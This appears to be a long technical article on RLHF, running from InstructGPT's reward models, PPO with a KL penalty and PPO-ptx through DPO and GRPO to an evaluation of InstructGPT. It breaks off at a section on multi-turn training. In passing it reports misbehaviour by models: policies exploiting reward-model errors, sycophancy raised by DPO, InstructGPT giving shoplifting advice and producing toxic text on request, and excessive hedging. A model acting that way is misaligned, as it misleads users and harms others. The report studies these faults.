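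To limit costs, InstructGPT's researchers had most comparisons judged by only one labeler each, so they could have looked for such conflicts only to a limited extent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator present requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise choices alone are not enough. InstructGPT collected rankings of four to nine responses, but its loss treats every pair as a separate choice and so does not use this advantage of rankings.

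### Feedback from models, rubrics and checkable answers

By 2026, human rankings were one of several sources of reward. Anthropic replaced some of them early on with its Constitutional AI method. In the method's reinforcement learning phase, a model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written list of principles. Anthropic also has Claude consult the company's 2026 constitution, a much longer document about how Claude should behave, to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

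Model-written comparisons are cheap, but they aren't necessarily more consistent than human ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers. GPT-4o's preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of the cases that could be checked for them, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can replace the judge with a program that compares a mathematics answer with the known solution or runs tests on the model's code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program takes very little compute and gives the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly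 can't be checked this way. Most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted, such as open-ended writing and brainstorming, falls into that category.

Rubrics extend the idea to such tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, and a language model checks the response against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

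where c_j is 1 if the response y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A response that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. With a single criterion that a program can verify, the formula reduces to a checkable answer.

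Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, instead of adding up the weights of the criteria met. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, this method scored 35.9%. Training on a judge's rating without a rubric scored 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer for comparison raised that to 31.7%. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, no better than the model-written ones, but model-written rubrics made without a reference answer scored 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

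The HealthBench gains may also be somewhat inflated, since GPT-4o-mini judged the responses both in training and in the main evaluation. A related experiment on science questions is less open to this objection because it used a multiple-choice test, on which rubric training beat plain ratings by up to a relative 7%.

Rubrics state the criteria that a single score leaves implicit, and developers can change a criterion without collecting new rankings. However, rubrics shift the difficulty to the judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the resulting dependence on the judge's quality as strong. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that ambiguous wording in a rubric can change the reward. Rubrics also don't settle disagreements between groups of users, because someone still has to decide whether caveats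 earn points.

Developers often combine these sources. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, cites an experiment in which checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar approach for a family of large open models. Programs and test cases score the easily verified tasks. For the rest, the developers replaced the conventional reward model, which is trained on extensive human annotation, with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers say this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

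Human comparisons can also train models that judge responses. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Its reinforcement learning stage uses only pairwise preferences, rewarding both models when their verdicts match those preferences.

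## How the policy is optimised against the reward model

Once OpenAI had a reward model, the last step of the InstructGPT method needed no further work from labelers. The policy starts as GPT-3 fine-tuned for two epochs on the demonstrations. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of that starting model.

### One training step

Each iteration uses a batch of 512 customer prompts. For each prompt, training goes through five stages:

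1. The policy writes one response, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished response and gives a single score.
3. The training program deducts the KL penalty, token by token.
4. A value function predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual reward gives each token an advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than predicted.
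5. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within a limit.

A full run had 256,000 episodes over 500 iterations, and the policy answered each prompt about eight times. For the largest model, this took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues call the training setup a bandit environment because each episode ends after one response. But PPO treats every token in that response as a separate action, so an early token can affect later ones. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO the same way when they trained models to summarise.

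### The KL penalty

The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π^RL is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and π^SFT is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, and InstructGPT used 0.02.

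A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. The program can therefore apply the penalty to each token separately. If the policy gives a token a probability of 30% and the reference gives it 10%, the log-ratio is 1.10 and the deduction is 0.022. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, the program adds a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the summed log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard, non-negative measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

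Suppose β is 0.02 and the policy writes two responses to the same prompt. The first scores 1.5 and has a summed log-ratio of 20, so the penalty is 0.4 and the net reward is 1.1. The second scores 1.8 and has a log-ratio of 60, so the penalty is 1.2 and the net reward is 0.6. Training therefore favours the first response, although the reward model scores the second higher. If both are 100 tokens long, the policy has made the first response's tokens about 22% more probable on average than they were under the reference, and the second's about 82% more probable. The second response's extra 0.3 points would offset a log-ratio 15 higher than the first's, but its log-ratio is 40 higher.

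The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to the ones the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. Without it, the policy can more easily overoptimise, finding responses that score well but that people would dislike. Too large a penalty leaves the policy little room to improve. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

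Other projects have set the penalty differently. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations keep β fixed, and used 0.05 in its own main experiments. A weaker penalty of 0.0325 improved runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but not runs with smaller ones. This may be because the larger reward model stayed accurate further from the reference. Values of β aren't directly comparable across projects, though, because the effect of β depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

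### From a reward to an update

A net reward of 1.1 is a good result on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.7 and a bad one where it usually gets 1.5. The value function supplies this comparison. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a formula for the advantage of the token at position t, which simplifies in InstructGPT's case to

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

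Here r_t is the reward at that token. It consists only of the KL deduction until the last token, where the reward model's score is added. V(s_t) is the predicted remaining reward before the token, and V(s_{t+1}) is the prediction after it. The original formula also discounts later rewards, but InstructGPT applied no discount.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage relies on predictions. Suppose the value function predicts 0.7 before a token and 1.0 after it, and the response eventually receives a reward of 1.1. Ignoring the token's small KL deduction, λ = 0 gives an advantage of 0.3, the change in the prediction. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is 0.4, the actual reward minus the prediction before the token. Predictions can be wrong, and actual rewards vary a lot between sampled responses, so an intermediate λ balances these two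 problems.

The value function learns during the same run by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model, which could already score text. Stiennon and colleagues had kept the value function's parameters entirely separate from the policy's, because updates to shared parameters could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

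PPO then changes the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising the probability to 12% but no further. With a negative advantage, it rewards lowering the probability to 8% but no further. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has somehow fallen to 5%, the formula uses the unclipped ratio, so training still pushes the probability back up.

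Clipping is useful because PPO makes several updates from one batch of samples, which become outdated as the policy changes. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and went through them once. At the first update, the policy is still the one that generated the samples, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping can affect only the other seven updates.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on updates using seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Updates with no limit averaged −0.39, which was below zero because of a very bad result on one task. Penalising the KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch averaged 0.74 at best. The policies were small networks that controlled simulated robots, so these results are only indirect evidence about language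 models.

InstructGPT used both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one iteration, but its point of comparison moves along with the policy. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen reference throughout the run, so it also limits small changes that add up over 500 iterations.

### The alignment tax and PPO-ptx

On several public benchmarks, policies trained with PPO on this reward scored below the GPT-3 models they came from. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of capability from making a model behave as intended. They worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models that were better at the affected tasks.

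Their remedy was to keep practising next-token prediction during reinforcement learning. They named the resulting variant PPO-ptx, and it is the version that the name InstructGPT normally refers to. Its full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

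where 𝔼 means an average. The first average covers the policy's responses to customer prompts. The second covers text from GPT-3's pretraining data and rises as the policy gives that text a higher probability. The coefficient γ was 27.8 for PPO-ptx and 0 for plain PPO. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every episode, which doubled the training time. With four per episode, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. In preliminary experiments, 32 per episode gave better human ratings but made training several times slower.

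These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage, F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
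| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, % correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the output's wording matches a correct answer or a reference translation. PPO-ptx recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation.

The recovery was less complete without worked examples. The SQuADv2 score rose from 43.7 with PPO to 59.9 with PPO-ptx, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3. The DROP score hardly recovered, rising from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. However, the model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP, so reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main cause of that loss. Scores on some benchmarks did not fall. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, PPO raised the score with worked examples from 61% to 71%.

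Adding the pretraining term worked better than increasing the KL penalty, a simpler remedy that also holds the policy near an earlier model. The researchers tested larger penalties on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ set to 0 and the penalty measured from the original GPT-3. Even at β = 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply. A γ of 20 or more restored both scores with only a small loss of reward. A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the models only on the policy's responses to customer prompts. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 there and still change on other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers directly.

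The mix had little effect on labelers' preferences and made training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. But besides taking more time, it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 52% with PPO to 29% with PPO-ptx for the smallest model, and from 75% to 69% for the largest. The alignment tax could also return with longer training. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

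### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons with just the policy and the reference. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as InstructGPT without the pretraining term, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The policy that does this best has a known form:

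$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) scales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher. If β is 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring response e, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. If β is 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the policy writes that response almost every time. A policy that fully optimised InstructGPT's objective would therefore vary its answers very little, except where the scores were close.

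Developers can't use this formula directly because computing Z(x) means adding up over every possible response. But it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the rewards in the reward model's loss with this expression gives the DPO loss for a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l:

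$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy thus serves as its own reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the score. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every score is 0 and the predicted chance of each preference is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's scores rank incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

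In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or exceeded PPO's response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It was also simpler to run, because the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

DPO's simplicity is also a limitation. PPO trains on responses from the current policy, while DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by an earlier model. If the policy develops a new fault that appears in none of the pairs, the loss has no example of it to penalise. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the winning response becomes less probable, as long as the losing response's probability falls by a larger factor. The derivation also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one score per response can explain everyone's choices.

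### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek kept the reinforcement learning but removed the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives two reasons. The value function is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token even though the reward model usually scores only the last one.

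GRPO instead has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of responses and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. PPO's clipped objective then uses these advantages as before.

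Like the reward model's training, GRPO's advantages rely only on comparisons within a prompt, so adding 10 to all four scores would change nothing.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives rare successes the most weight. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO therefore works best on prompts that the policy sometimes gets right.

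Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which makes it very hard to credit particular tokens, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes. If a response ends well, any mistaken step in it becomes more probable along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that rewards each reasoning step, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This version needs a reward model that can score steps separately.

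GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward, so that it affects the advantages. DeepSeekMath used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. These figures compare the model with itself before reinforcement learning, so they don't show that GRPO beats PPO.

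GRPO saves memory but has to generate more text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because the only baseline for each response is the other responses to the same prompt.

### What current models use

Developers of openly documented models often use DPO followed by reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The preference tuning used DPO, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), and the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check. Tülu 3, another open family of models, was trained in the same sequence.

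The pairs for DPO no longer need to come from people. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. Another 125,000 came from a GPT model acting as judge. DPO also more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on only the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the pairs from the large and small models.

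For reinforcement learning, many developers now use GRPO or a similar algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO for its general model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) and then for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to R1-Zero's pretrained model, with rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's training therefore skipped InstructGPT's first step and used no learned reward model. *APPO* (2026) lists several related algorithms, including DAPO from ByteDance and CISPO from the MiniMax-M1 project.

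Some of these changes loosen the limits that InstructGPT placed on the policy. DAPO's Clip-Higher technique raises the upper clipping bound to counter entropy collapse, in which the policy's outputs lose their variety. *WildTrace* (2026) also used a higher upper bound when it trained an Olmo 3 model with GRPO. The probability of a token with a positive advantage could rise by 27.2% before clipping took effect, while that of a token with a negative advantage could fall by 20%.

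Some developers also leave out the KL penalty. *F-TIS* (2026) cites earlier work that found the penalty brought no benefit in GRPO training and used extra memory and computation, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omitted it from its main runs. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because the program applies the same test however much the policy has changed. The original reason for the penalty still applies when a learned reward model scores responses to open-ended requests.

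*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes how Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 instead use an objective based on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference policies. K2's training compares each reward with the average reward, much as GRPO does. Training for both models also periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so the policy can keep moving away from where it started. The paper proves that a close variant of this procedure approaches the best achievable reward, and the proof depends on these resets.

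Most of these examples are open models, so they are weak evidence about which algorithms are used to train closed ones. Most of the examples no longer use a value function, but GRPO still uses PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

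## What the InstructGPT experiments showed

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by asking labelers to compare its responses with those of other models. They also ran the models on public benchmarks for truthfulness, toxicity, bias and traditional language tasks. The results are from 2022 and concern models built on GPT-3, so the absolute scores have little bearing on current models, but the differences between them still help show what each step of the method does.

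### The design of the comparisons

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size, they compared the SFT model and two reinforcement learning models, PPO and PPO-ptx, with GPT-3. They tested GPT-3 both on its own and with a few-shot prefix, a set of worked examples placed before the user's instruction. Two of the researchers competed to find a good prefix. Each spent an hour with GPT-3, and the prefix with the highest reward model score won.

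The test set contained 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers compared each model's output with that of the 175B SFT model, which was the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. They also rated every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task.

Most of the test prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

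### Which responses labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix 71 ± 4% of the time. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did, and attempted the wrong task less often.

The best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 on customers' prompts, even though GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters. The smaller model did not match the larger one's abilities, however. With worked examples in the prompt, it chose the sensible continuation in 56% of HellaSwag questions, compared with 79% for GPT-3, and it scored 24 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 35. Many customers' requests evidently depended more on whether the model attempted the task than on its knowledge.

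The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of the 175B GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset and the other on about a million from T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. Labelers chose the FLAN version over the SFT model only 30% of the time and the T0 version only 27%, a larger gap than Ouyang and colleagues suggest when they describe both versions as slightly worse. The SFT model had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. One likely reason for the gap is that classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' use.

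Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 175B model together took about 1.8% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure leaves out the labelers' work and the experimental runs, but the researchers say the total cost was still a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would, and that aligning existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones. They limited this conclusion to the kinds of language tasks their customers had, and the HellaSwag and DROP scores support that limit.

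### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

OpenAI published a summary of the safety results, which it describes as combined across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up content, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
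| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, the output should contain only information from the prompt. The paper reports made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs on such tasks and 41% of GPT-3's. The summary gives a lower figure for InstructGPT, which OpenAI does not explain. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up at most about half as often as GPT-3.

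TruthfulQA has 817 short questions that people may answer wrongly because of a common false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An earlier version of the InstructGPT paper says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The later conference version by Ouyang and colleagues says only "more often". Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the benchmark, found that its automatic scoring rated InstructGPT higher than human raters did. The scoring model had learned to associate caveats with truthfulness, and InstructGPT wrote many of them. Its long answers also mentioned many relevant facts without necessarily asserting them, which probably made them look more informative than they were.

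On TruthfulQA, human ratings showed what the paper calls small but significant improvements in truthfulness over GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3B InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, even though labelers had preferred its outputs to those of the 175B GPT-3.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and scored the completions with an automatic classifier. The effect of training depended on the instruction. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, the 175B InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. With no instruction, the scores were almost the same, at 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, at 0.400 against 0.285. Training had made the model better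 at following instructions, including the instruction to be offensive. Human raters confirmed the results for the polite instruction and for no instruction on a smaller set of prompts.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly a model divides its probability between the two. An even split scores 1 and complete certainty scores 0. On the Winogender pairs, which cover gender and occupation, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With an instruction to be respectful, GPT-3 rose to 0.796, while InstructGPT fell to 0.696, which counts as more bias. However, any confident choice counts as biased on this measure, even one that goes against the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern except that the trained models were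 more certain.

InstructGPT also did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in how often it produced sexual or violent content, denigrated protected groups or encouraged abuse. OpenAI reports that the rates were equally low for both models, so these comparisons could hardly have shown an improvement.

### What each stage contributed

Labelers consistently ranked GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, then the SFT model, with the models trained with reinforcement learning highest. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the prefix, which took two people an hour each to produce. Part of the 85% therefore reflects how poorly GPT-3 does without a suitable prompt.

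InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time and few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time. It is slightly surprising that the first figure is not lower, since the SFT model ranked above few-shot GPT-3, but the margins of error overlap. These results suggest that reinforcement learning improved the model considerably beyond what demonstrations had achieved.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though. Reinforcement learning started from a different model than the SFT baseline. More importantly, InstructGPT and the baseline used different amounts and kinds of human data. Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts for the baseline's demonstrations, but 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, so some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from more relevant prompts, as well as from more labeling. An SFT model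 whose demonstrations took as much labor as InstructGPT's training data would have been a fairer baseline, but the researchers did not train one.

The contributions of demonstrations and reinforcement learning also differ by measure. Demonstrations alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity and about three quarters of the gain in appropriateness for a customer assistant. On TruthfulQA, all of the improvement came with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT made up content more than twice as often as the SFT model did. The SFT model's lower rate may be partly due to short answers, since the demonstrations were mostly brief and a brief answer leaves less room for invention. In the human ratings of the toxicity test, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate responses.

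Researchers continued to disagree about how much reinforcement learning mattered. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning works nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and the successful ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could have benefited from both reinforcement learning and demonstrations, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

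Impressions of OpenAI's public models are weak evidence for another reason. OpenAI said it trained its deployed InstructGPT models with a slightly different method from the paper's. Many people assumed that a later model, text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that its author spent months attributing that model's odd behaviour to RLHF before learning that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF to train it.

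### Generalisation and failures

InstructGPT could follow some instructions of kinds rare in its training data, including requests in languages other than English and questions about code. The researchers did not measure this ability. They showed only examples, for which they had picked the prompts, and some of the responses were flawed. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote mostly in English and sometimes called the frog a "groda", the Swedish word for frog.

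Ouyang and colleagues list several simple mistakes that the 175B model still made. For example, it sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect this happened because the training set had too few prompts with false premises.

The model also hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. This is probably because labelers were instructed to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model could have learned to favour hedging in general. Evans and colleagues noticed the same hedging on TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT often wrote that a question was hard to answer because it depended on several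 factors. They point out that such an answer is false if those factors are not what makes the question hard.

Performance also dropped when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

InstructGPT's most serious failure was that it complied with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it wrote a paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3 returned a list of unrelated questions, so it was harmless only because it did not answer. Labelers had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and InstructGPT followed that priority.

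### Whose preferences the model learned

InstructGPT learned from the choices of about 40 labelers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that it learned human values in general. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The researchers influenced the labelers' choices by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases.

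Customers influenced the models through their prompts, and what they wanted was not always good for the people who used their products. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the group was biased towards those employees' networks. The researchers conclude that no single model can suit everyone, and suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

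A more basic problem with the 85% figure is that the labelers who judged the responses had not written the prompts. They had to guess what the customer wanted, and they could not see how the customer would use the output. They marked the intention as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts, and they may have been confident but wrong about it in other cases.

Random mistakes of this kind can't explain the result, because they would push the figure towards 50%. A consistent difference between what labelers and customers prefer could explain it, however. For example, if labelers liked thorough, cautious answers more than customers did, the comparison would overstate how much InstructGPT helped customers. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that this may have happened.

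The researchers' main check used the separate group of unscreened labelers. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had produced the training data. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned its own labelers' tastes, and that the result did not come from selecting people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. But the unscreened labelers came from the same two companies and were also judging responses to prompts that other people had written. If labelers as a group differ from users, both groups would have the same bias.

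A better test would have asked customers to compare responses to their own prompts, though people's stated preferences about answers meant for them are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They repeated 73.9% of their choices when they had first rated the chosen response much better, but only 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. A record of which responses customers went on to use would have been even more informative. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its platform after more than a year of beta testing, which suggests that customers were at least reasonably satisfied, but its announcement gives no figures on their choices.

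Unlike real users, neither group of labelers could reply to the model, and none of the InstructGPT experiments measured a whole conversation. When a test prompt contained a dialogue, labelers judged only the next response. QuAC, the benchmark with a series of questions about a passage, put the earlier questions and their answers in the prompt, so the model answered only the last question and never had to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

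## What is lost when a conversation is trained one response at a time

InstructGPT's method can train a policy to respond well to the conversation so far, but each training episode ends before the user replies. Describing the whole conversation in reinforcement learning terms makes it easier to see what this leaves out.

### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, treat a conversation as a series of H turns. The user opens with a message x₁. At turn h, the state is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message:

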